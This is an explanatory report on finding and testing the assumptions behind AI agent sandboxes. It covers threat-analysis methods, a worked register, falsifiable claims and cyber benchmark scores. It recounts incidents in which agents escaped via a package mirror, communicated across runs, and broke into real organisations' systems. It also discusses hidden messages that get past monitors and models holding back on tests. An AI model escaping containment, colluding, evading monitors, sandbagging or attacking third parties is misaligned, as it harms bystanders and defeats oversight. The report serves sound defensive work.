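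This is encouraging, though it is still a single exercise on paper. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA for comparison. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same problems. His list of components also describes the weaker monitoring model as incapable of scheming, and he does not question this in any of the four scenarios. Analysts who copy component descriptions from a design also adopt its assumptions about capabilities.

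The other applications of STPA to AI that Mylius cites concern narrower systems or the process of developing AI in general. When he examined frontier companies' safety frameworks, he found workshops, expert discussions and forecasts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He recommends that a company try STPA on a real system, with accurate information from the people who built it.

### Assumption-Based Planning: asking what would make the plan fail

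RAND's method for the Army has five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions, decide which of them could fail during the plan's time frame, choose signposts that would indicate failure, act to keep the assumptions true, and prepare in case they fail anyway. The first two steps matter most for finding assumptions a document leaves unstated.

Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for statements of what the organisation will do, especially those that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could sensibly decide otherwise. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, since hardly any army would plan for the opposite. For each choice, the analyst asks what must be true for it to be the right one, then considers whether the plan would have to change if that were false.

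The invented laboratory's document might say "a monitoring model will read every report before release". This is a choice, because the laboratory could have used human readers or allowed only fixed answers. It is the right choice only if the monitoring model detects whatever a later reader could recover from a report. If the agent can write messages that the monitor misses, the laboratory can't safely release the reports, so the reviewer adds this assumption, A4, to the register.

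In the second step, planners fix a period and list events that could plausibly happen within it. Dewar and colleagues warn them not to confuse how fast things can change with how fast they expect change to happen. For a laboratory, one obvious event is the arrival of a stronger model, which could make an assumption that is safe for the next month unsafe later in the design's life.

This method depends heavily on access to the people who wrote the document. Dewar and colleagues could consult both the documents and their authors, which they considered ideal. An outsider with only the document can still examine its choices, but may not be able to tell whether its authors overlooked an assumption or preferred not to write it down.

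### Defeaters: keeping the evidence and doubting the claim

Another way to find assumptions is to list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though its evidence is true. This works only if someone has already written down the claims and the evidence.

Suppose the invented laboratory has tested three of its assumptions, and the model failed to exploit the mirror, leave the virtual machine or get a hidden message past the monitor. The reviewer accepts all three results as accurate and asks how each claim could still be false. Some answers apply to only one claim. For example, the testers may have tried only the kinds of hidden message they already knew. Another answer applies to all three claims, which is that the model was capable of more than it did in the test, either because it held back or because the testers gave it too little help. This is A5, which a reviewer is unlikely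 to find by studying equipment or data flows, because it concerns the tests and not the sandbox.

The method works less well when the design has no evidence to start from. It also encourages people to doubt existing claims more than to look for missing ones. Mylius in effect suggests combining it with STPA, by building the safety case's claims from the losses, hazards and scenarios that STPA identifies. If an incident then disproves an assumption, the laboratory can trace which claims to revise.

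### The register for the invented design

The register below brings together the results for the invented design. The second column contains the wording, also invented, that led to each entry.

| Assumption | Wording in the plan | What depends on it | Method that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the agent cannot exploit the mirror | "Agents install packages only through the internal mirror" | Keeping every run off the internet | STRIDE; also the attack tree |
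| A2: the agent cannot break out of the container and virtual machine | "Each run is isolated in its own virtual machine" | Protection of the host and of other runs on it | Attack tree |
| A3: runs cannot contact each other | "Runs do not communicate with each other" | Any argument that considers one run at a time | STPA; also STRIDE with two runs in the diagram |
| A4: reports carry no hidden messages | "A monitoring model will read every report before release" | Safe release of 20,000 reports a month | Assumption-Based Planning; also STPA |
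| A5: the capability tests showed the model's full ability | "The model failed all escape tests" | The test evidence for A1, A2 and A4 | Defeaters |

The full register also has columns for evidence and expiry dates, which the reviewer fills in after comparing each row with the available tests. She keeps a separate list of configuration claims, such as the claim that the shared credential prevents uploads.

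The third column matters most when an assumption proves false. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording which threats an analyst dropped because of each assumption, so that she can return to them. The assumptions also depend on each other. An agent that controls the mirror can probably use it to store messages, so if A1 is false, A3 is in doubt as well.

### What each method finds, misses and costs

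| Method | Best at finding | Easily misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Abilities the model would need at each server and data flow | Contact between runs, if the diagram has only one; unintended channels | Sorting through a large number of threats |
| Attack tree | Routes that the designer dismissed without a reason | Routes that nobody imagined; work shared between runs | Expert time, which grows with each branch |
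| STPA | Failures in which every part works as designed; human and organisational causes | Limits on ability built into the descriptions of components | A detailed map of the whole system |
| Assumption-Based Planning | Beliefs behind the main design choices | Technical details that the plan never mentions | Access to the plan's authors |
| Defeaters | Gaps between the tests and the claims | Barriers for which nobody has made a claim | Little, if a safety case already exists |

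Figures on how long these analyses take are scarce. Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants took two and a half hours to apply four of STRIDE's six categories to part of one service. Mylius reports that two engineers at Google worked part-time for five months on a trial of STPA, which examined the reliability of a service rather than AI. They found defects, and Google said an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

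There is even less evidence on which method finds more assumptions. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes earlier threat-analysis experiments as inconclusive on some measures of performance. A comparison on AI containment would be harder because nobody has a complete list of assumptions to score the results against. For a small design, it seems sensible to search the wording, apply STRIDE to a diagram with two runs, and finish with defeaters. STPA is worth the extra effort where a failure would be serious or where many people and systems share control.

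### When to stop searching

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions from the security writer Adam Shostack, the last of which is whether the team did a good enough job. Nobody can answer that with certainty. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, but expect lists to become more complete as planners repeat the exercise.

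The best available check is for two reviewers to search separately and compare their lists before discussing them. Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants made widely different assumptions from the same diagram and instructions, so a second reviewer will probably find some that the first missed. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of the total number of assumptions, using a formula from biologists' counts of animals. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* assumptions, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose one reviewer of the invented design finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 15, and together they have found 14. If only 4 appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18, so they should keep searching.

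The formula treats the two searches as independent and every unstated assumption as equally easy to find, and neither is quite true. Reviewers with the same training tend to find and miss the same assumptions, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A better pair is an engineer who runs the servers and someone who studies how models behave, neither of whom should have designed the system.

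Once reviewers have finished their list, they can check it against past incidents, a test that doesn't depend on their agreeing with each other. They can take the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's later discovery that isolated agents could communicate through shared hardware, and look for a row that covers each failure. If a row is missing, they should repeat the method that ought to have found it, because other assumptions of the same kind may be missing too. A list that passes may still omit assumptions behind failures that haven't happened yet.

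A list of assumptions can also be too long to use. Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many, but advise planners to err on the side of keeping them and to cut only those whose failure would change the plan least. They also want the organisation's leaders to make or approve the cuts. In a laboratory, whoever is accountable for the design should therefore sign off on each assumption that the reviewers decide not to check.

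## Rewriting an assumption as a claim that a test could refute

The register for the invented design has short entries such as A1, "the agent cannot exploit the mirror". They are good enough for a list, but a tester couldn't do much with them. The same is true of "the model cannot escape", which is what most containment designs assume.

A single escape should refute that sentence. But the sentence doesn't specify a model, a sandbox or a length of time, so its defenders could reply that this model had unusual permissions or that the server was out of date. A test in which nothing escapes doesn't prove the sentence either, because the model might escape on the next attempt or with a larger budget. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains more generally that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because security depends on what happens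 in future.

The pessimistic claim that "the model will escape" also can't be refuted unless it comes with a deadline. Herley had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it. A reviewer who rejects every design because a model might one day beat it is relying on a claim that no evidence could refute.

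Herley draws a useful distinction between assumptions about attackers. If a designer wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but no observation will ever correct her if she wrongly assumes that the attacker can. Capability assumptions are correctable if they are specific enough.

### What the claim has to specify

The table fills in seven fields for A1, using invented figures.

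| Field | Entry for A1 | Why the claim needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact build that the runs will use | A newer build may be more skilled |
| Tools and permissions | A command line, the shared read credential and a connection to the mirror | More permissions mean more ways to attack |
| Budget per attempt | 10 million tokens and 24 hours, the most that any run gets | Some models succeed only after long work |
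| Target software and configuration | The mirror's exact release and settings, including its internet connection | An update or a changed setting can open a new route |
| Tolerated success rate | 1 in 2 million attempts | No test can confirm "never" |
| Number of opportunities | 20,000 a month, counting each run as one | Even a rare success becomes likely after enough attempts |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the test, or sooner if the model, its permissions or the mirror changes | Attack techniques improve |

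The word "exploit" also has to go, because it describes a method, and people can argue about whether a method counts. OpenAI's agents left messages on its package server with permissions they already had, which some engineers wouldn't call an exploit. Herley's analysis takes for granted that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, so the claim should name outcomes that a tester can see. In full, A1 becomes:

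> In each run, the stated build of the model has a command line, the shared read credential, 10 million tokens and 24 hours. It may try to make the stated release and configuration of the mirror contact any address other than its package suppliers, run a command, or store or change a file. It will succeed in at most 1 run in 2 million, even if it tries in every run. The claim covers 20,000 runs a month. It lapses after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its permissions or the mirror.

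At that rate the laboratory would expect one success in a hundred months. A test could easily refute the claim. If the model succeeded once in 500 attempts, the claim would almost certainly be false, since the chance of even one success would be about 1 in 4,000 if the claim were true. If all 500 attempts failed, the result would be consistent with the claim, but also with a far higher success rate.

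The success rate in the claim is separate from the reviewer's confidence that the claim is true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose forecasts are right 95% of the time. They point out that a developer can choose between a very strong claim that deserves little confidence and a weaker one that may deserve more. "The model cannot exploit the mirror" is a very strong claim, and the rewritten A1 is weaker in order to be more credible.

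If a test refutes the claim, the laboratory shouldn't just add an exception and carry on. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) borrows from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos the idea that security claims should develop through counterexamples. For A1, this would mean repairing the mirror, writing a new claim about the repaired version and testing that claim. OpenAI skipped the testing step in July 2026, when it patched its package server and resumed cyber evaluations.

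### Which assumptions need the strongest evidence

A laboratory can't test every assumption equally hard. RAND's planning method picks out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends on them) and "vulnerable" (they could plausibly fail), to use the terms in Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. To find the load-bearing ones, the reviewer supposes that each assumption is false and follows the consequences through the design.

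If A1 is false, an agent can use the mirror's internet connection. It can probably also leave files there for other runs, so A3 fails too. It could change packages that other runs install and so get its code into their virtual machines without breaking out of its own, which makes A2 irrelevant. The monitoring model's check on reports also matters much less once an agent has another way to send information out.

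If A2 is false, the failure would be serious but might go no further. At OpenAI, an agent that had taken over its virtual machine couldn't get past the outbound rules directly. If A3 alone is false, the agent gains no new way out, though runs can combine their work on getting past the existing barriers. If A4 alone is false, information leaks, but the agent can't act outside unless somebody acts on what it sends. If A5 is false, the agent gains no direct way out, but A1, A2 and A4 lose much of their support. A1 and A5 therefore belong at the top of the list.

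An assumption like A1 needs the strongest evidence. Suppose an agent must defeat two barriers, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If defeating the first barrier also opens the second, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with the first barrier alone. The evidence for the first barrier must then be good enough to justify the whole design.

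Confidence in the whole argument also falls with each assumption that has to hold. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a seven-part fragment of the safety-case template by Goemans and colleagues requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. The same calculation for the invented design's five assumptions gives about 99% each. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and all necessary, and Barrett and colleagues say the result could improve for an argument with several separate lines of support.

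To decide which doubts to tackle first, they consider how much each one affects the conclusion, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. The amount of work can change the order. For example, removing the mirror's internet connection might take less work than gathering enough evidence that no agent can misuse it.

### The assumptions behind the test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations rest on assumptions of their own. In the usual procedure they describe, developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the harmful act) and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it is safe to deploy. That inference holds only if the testers have covered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks track the real ability, and the model has shown all it can do. Forecasts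 about the next model also depend on lesser "precursor" abilities appearing early enough for testers to notice them and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of this for human misuse, where testers only have to outdo the people who might misuse the model. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might use routes that no human has considered. Containment concerns this harder case, although A1 is so narrow that some of the difficulty doesn't arise.

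Coverage of threats is a good example. Nobody can list every way a model might cause harm, but A1 concerns one server and a few visible outcomes. A tester can watch what the mirror does, so she doesn't need to predict how the model will make it do that. She could still miss a route that exists only in deployment, such as one that depends on what other runs have left behind. She could also miss an outcome that isn't on the list. If the list had omitted "store a file", the test would have missed the way OpenAI's agents first used their server.

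Proxy tasks are a greater problem. Barnett and Thiergart say that a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous thing requires the skill that the task measures. Exercises in corrupting a program's memory would not meet that condition for A1, since an agent might succeed by using a badly configured permission instead. Testing the model on a copy of the real mirror removes much of this problem, but it still assumes that the model showed its full ability, which is A5.

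A laboratory might treat the ability to use a known flaw in the mirror as a precursor, hoping that a model will learn this some time before it can find an unknown flaw. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap may be shorter than the time between tests, or that both abilities may appear together. Events at OpenAI support their worry, since agents went from a failed attempt on the package server to a successful one in under three weeks. Some of that improvement came from sharing notes, so a developer who tracked only training would have missed it.

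Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of this rule could stop a lot of work. A containment reviewer can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by recording the test's assumptions next to A1 and refusing to rely on A1 if any of them is unsupported.

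### The 2024 template for a cyber inability argument

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template when developers still relied largely on inability arguments. It addresses people who might use a model for cyberattacks, and its main chain has three links:

1. A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers test the easiest harmful scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to manage harder ones.
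2. Proxy tasks stand in for the attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, the format that ExploitGym also uses. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The model must not raise the user to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
3. An evaluation result shows that the model stayed below that level, with evidence that the testers ran the test properly and drew out the model's ability.

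Each step can fail. Developers may not know about some attack methods because governments keep them secret. Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly, and an overall score may hide skills that are more dangerous in combination. Testers may also fail to draw out what the model can do.

The template has no test for entirely new kinds of attack. It relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's readiness to take the system offline, though Goemans and colleagues concede that developers have strong incentives to keep it running.

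Applying the template to A1 makes the model the attacker and the mirror the target. This weakens the reasoning about easy scenarios, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model, and vice versa. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by autonomous systems to future research and called the ability to carry them out speculative.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that an inability argument would no longer hold for the models involved, whatever they had scored on exercises. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters, but an inability argument has to hold without safeguards. The models succeeded partly by working together, which the template's tests of a single system would not have measured.

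Developers can still use the argument for weaker models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a developer can usually clear a model well behind the frontier by showing that it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. A developer with a frontier model can't do this and has to defend narrower claims, such as A1, one barrier at a time.

### Whether failed tests can support the claim

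Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish the upper bounds on ability that containment needs. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 test. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% was far from an upper bound. They don't think more thorough testing of the current kind can solve this, because testers have no principled way to know when they have found everything a model can do.

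The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, is more optimistic, holding that a developer can show that risk is sufficiently low if the model lacks an ability the harm requires. Its conditions resemble the fields of the rewritten A1. It says developers should test the model they will deploy or a very similar one, preferably also in a version that rarely refuses, and give it the tools and prompts a realistic attacker would have. They should allow a margin for better techniques and may treat the result as valid only for a limited time. The Forum also warns that a negative result may reflect a badly designed experiment.

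Most of the Forum's advice concerns human attackers, whose skill and money testers can estimate, so it doesn't fully answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection about models that act alone. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on one set of tasks predicts performance on similar tasks from the same set, but they object that real tasks don't come from the test set. This objection is weaker the more closely a test of A1 copies the model, mirror, permissions and budget of the real runs.

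Tests in which the model fails can therefore support a bounded claim, though probably not enough for A1 as written. Several hundred serious attempts without a success would be good evidence that the model can't reliably misuse this mirror. They would be little evidence about whether the success rate is as low as 1 in 2 million, so the design would need another barrier to reduce the remaining risk.

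*The HACMS program*, an article on using mathematical proof to eliminate exploitable bugs, discusses CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code for a computer to run) whose makers had proved that it works correctly. In 2011 a researcher reported bugs in CompCert, but they were in parts that the proof had taken for granted. He found none in the middle part of the program after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler he tested had bugs there. Test results are much weaker than a proof, but they can also fail because of something they take for granted. A reviewer of A1 should therefore find out who can change the mirror's settings and whether they would tell her about a change.

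## What general cyber benchmarks can show about a particular sandbox

A reviewer checking A1, the assumption that the agent cannot exploit the mirror, may well find that nobody has tested the model against that mirror. She will probably find published scores on general cyber benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of security tasks that don't reproduce the sandbox under review. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model has a 20% chance of getting through the mirror, but it can still rule out some arguments for A1.

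### What the main benchmarks measure

Capture-the-flag sets come from competitions for human hackers. *Cybench* (2024) has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. In the version that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, the model gets a command line and Python, and has three tries at submitting a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the tasks at the first attempt, according to company figures cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026).

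Other benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The model gets the source code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input must crash the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one, as Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The best systems reproduced about 20% of the flaws when the benchmark came out. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

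A crash alone doesn't give an attacker control. *CVE-Bench* (2025) therefore tests whether a model can use critical flaws in 40 web applications to do real damage, such as reading private files. Testers can use a prompt that describes the flaw or a "zero-day" prompt that doesn't. The flaws are publicly known in both cases, so a good zero-day score doesn't show that a model can find an unknown flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists results of 10% or less for zero-day prompts in March 2025 and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The 90% comes from 34 of the 40 tasks, in an early version whose scoring later turned out to have faults.

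*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, focuses on building exploits. It uses 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use the flaw to run code without permission and retrieve a flag, and another model then checks that it used the assigned flaw. With a limit of two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). By September 2026, OpenAI had reported scores of 42.4% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without a time limit (*GPT-6 Astra*).

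Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can join many steps into one attack. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a company network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that they would take human experts 20 hours. The model has standard attack tools, and its goal is to steal data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

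### Why a high score tells the reviewer more than a low one

If a model produces a working exploit, a designer's claim that it lacks the skill to do so is wrong. The claim could still be wrong if the model fails the task, since the model may have had too little time, refused to help or got stuck on something irrelevant.

UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but UK AISI warned at the time that this didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer who had used the April result to support an inability claim would have had to withdraw that claim within weeks.

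Low scores are also limited because they average over many pieces of software, while a sandbox has one mirror and one kernel. A model that fails 95% of the tasks may still be able to exploit the software a particular sandbox uses. GPT-5.5 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Mythos Preview overall but more of the kernel tasks, 22 against 12. The kernel figure is more relevant to A2, the assumption that the agent cannot break out of its container and virtual machine.

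A model with a high score might still fail against a particular kernel. Wang and colleagues note that a change of version or settings can alter a kernel's behaviour so much that an attacker needs a different approach for each build. But given the high score, the designer can't argue that the model is incapable of exploiting kernels at all, and needs some other reason to think that this one will withstand an attack by the model.

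### Conditions that make a score too high

Exploit benchmarks usually include information about where to look for the flaw. In the invented design, the agent would have to find a flaw in the mirror without that help. Hints about a flaw's location raised the rate of successful exploits from 63% to 96% in a test on programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

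A model may also have read about the flaws it is tested on during training. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that earlier exposure to old flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra's score fell to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on run length.

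Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and the new test also includes full Chrome releases. For A1, some of what the model remembers is a real advantage. If the mirror runs an old release with published flaws, a model that has read about them is more dangerous than one that hasn't.

Most benchmarks also leave out defences. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym without standard protections such as randomised memory addresses, then repeated the solved tasks with these switched on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Server software normally has such protections, so the lower figures are more relevant to the reviewer. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could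 attack a well-defended system.

### Conditions that make a score too low

ExploitGym counts a success only if the model used the assigned flaw. This is useful for comparing models on the same problem, but which flaw the agent used doesn't matter for containment. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but got credit for 120. Most of the uncredited flags came from other flaws the models found in the same software. A reviewer of A1 should therefore ask for the total number of flags captured.

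Time limits also hold scores down. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new ones at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour. A1 allows each run 24 hours. Other details of the set-up can matter as much. Machine Heart reports a score of about 26% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, nearly twice its result in the original paper.

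Some of ExploitGym's tasks have no solution. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited in the default setting. If 65% can, then Astra, which scored 42.4%, solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks that no model had solved, which suggests that at least 78% are solvable, unless some of the earlier solutions relied on flaws other than the intended ones. On either estimate, Astra failed far fewer solvable tasks than its score suggests.

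A benchmark stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike partly because scores on many of the benchmarks used to compare them were already close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks showed a clear gap. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench because its scores had also approached the maximum. A laboratory therefore shouldn't carry A1 over to a new model just because the new model and its predecessor both scored 95% on an old test.

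### When the software is different

The direction of the error is harder to guess when the benchmark and the sandbox contain different kinds of software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), David Brumley, who presented ExploitBench's first results, warned against extrapolating from them. He said that Chrome is a very large program that people have checked for years, and that the same models might perform differently against a web application.

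CVE-Bench is a better guide to A1 than ExploitBench, even though it is older and nearly saturated, because a package mirror is more like a web application than a browser engine. For A2, the ExploitGym kernel tasks and the container escapes in SandboxEscapeBench (Marchand et al.) are more useful than CVE-Bench or ExploitBench.

Some failures would not show up in any exploit benchmark. ExploitGym rewards only unauthorised code execution, so OpenAI's agents would have scored nothing for leaving messages on the package server, even though a stored file is enough to break A1.

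### Do the scores predict success against real targets?

The most direct comparison comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills and worked with OpenAI on the assessment. The paper gives results for the same two models on narrow exercises, longer simulated operations, and current commercial software and hardware. In the last test, the model was given an objective, but nobody had planted a flaw for it to find.

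| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Long simulated operations | 27% | 59% |
| Real products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The narrow tasks ranked the two models correctly but poorly predicted how either would do against real products. They also greatly understated the difference between the models, since Astra solved two and a half times as many real-product challenges as Sol. Even Irregular's own difficulty forecasts weren't very accurate. Sol did about equally well on the challenges rated easy, medium and hard, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Neither solved any in the top grade, and Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the gap between narrow-task and real-product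 results is wide enough that a reviewer shouldn't use a narrow-task score to estimate how a model would do against a real server.

Defenders can change the result even more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had an AI agent attack simulated networks, first alone and then with other AI agents defending them. On two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the attacker captured every flag when alone and none when the defenders used their best strategy. In a military exercise, it took all 16 machines when alone and none with a defender present. In a business scenario, it still got in against a defender, but took 45% fewer machines and worked at a third of the speed. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the military and business exercises, so an independent replication would help.

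These results give little support to the invented design, because the defenders in the experiment were repairing machines and watching for intrusions during the attack, while the design's monitoring model reads a report after the run has ended. Defences on the machines themselves don't give complete protection either. In the realistic networks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), some models altered their attack code to get past them.

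A model that already has a working exploit can still need hours to adapt it to a particular target. In *php2shell*, a small trial by the security company Hacktron, five models received the same working exploit for a flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, and had to adapt it to a realistic wiki server. Two succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. A third got the exploit to work on its own local copy but not on the server, even after more than 20 hours. Although this was one company's trial on one target, both successes came well within the 24 hours that A1 allows, so the need to adapt an attack might not protect the mirror from the strongest models.

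### Why general benchmarks are still worth running

Running a general benchmark is cheap compared with building a copy of a sandbox and attacking it. Running GPT-5.5 once through all 898 ExploitGym tasks cost about $31,000, based on Wang and colleagues' figures. Outsiders can run a public benchmark without seeing a laboratory's confidential network plans. They can also compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same tasks.

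Repeated use of the same benchmarks also reveals trends. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of shorter exercises to keep results comparable over time, though it knows this understates their ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A jump like that is a good reason to retest the mirror immediately rather than waiting for the 90 days in A1 to run out.

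General benchmarks can also help a laboratory prioritize its testing. If a model fails even easy tasks on several benchmarks, despite plenty of time and good tools, it is less likely to exploit the mirror than a model that solves them. That isn't enough to confirm A1, but it could justify testing the stronger model first.

### What a score allows the reviewer to write about A1

Suppose the model in the invented design scores 20% on a benchmark like ExploitGym. That is about 180 working exploits against real software. The reviewer could write:

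> The model can turn some known flaws into working attacks when someone points them out, so the design must not assume it cannot write exploits. This score does not show how often the model would succeed against the mirror, and it does not support A1.

She should not write that the model "fails four times out of five", because some of those failures were probably on impossible tasks, and the mirror might resemble the tasks that the model solved.

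If the score is 90%, she should first check the result, because 90% may be more than the share of ExploitGym's tasks that anyone can solve honestly. The scoring might be faulty, or the model might have cheated. If the result holds up, or comes from a benchmark with a higher ceiling, she could write:

> The model can exploit nearly all flaws of the tested kinds once someone points them out. We assume it can exploit any published, unpatched flaw in the mirror. We will not rely on A1 without strong evidence from tests on the mirror itself.

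As rewritten, A1 concerns one release of one mirror, so neither score refutes it, and even a score of zero on other software couldn't confirm it.

The 90% statement also doesn't show whether the model can find new flaws, which matters most if the laboratory keeps its mirror fully patched. To judge that, the reviewer has to look beyond the score to what the model found during testing. According to Irregular, Astra discovered a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database server, including its latest release, and used it to run code on the server. A package mirror is also server software that agents reach over a network. If the invented laboratory used Astra, an up-to-date mirror would not by itself give its reviewer good reason to believe A1.

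## Testing the sandbox that will actually be used

Benchmarks built on other software can't show whether A1 holds, so someone has to test the mirror itself. Before anyone attacks it, the reviewer should check whether the environment the engineers built matches the one in the document.

### Checking that the barrier exists

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape in July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems.

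All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by Irregular, the outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither company noticed until the review. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.
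- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

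In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented this. It then broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

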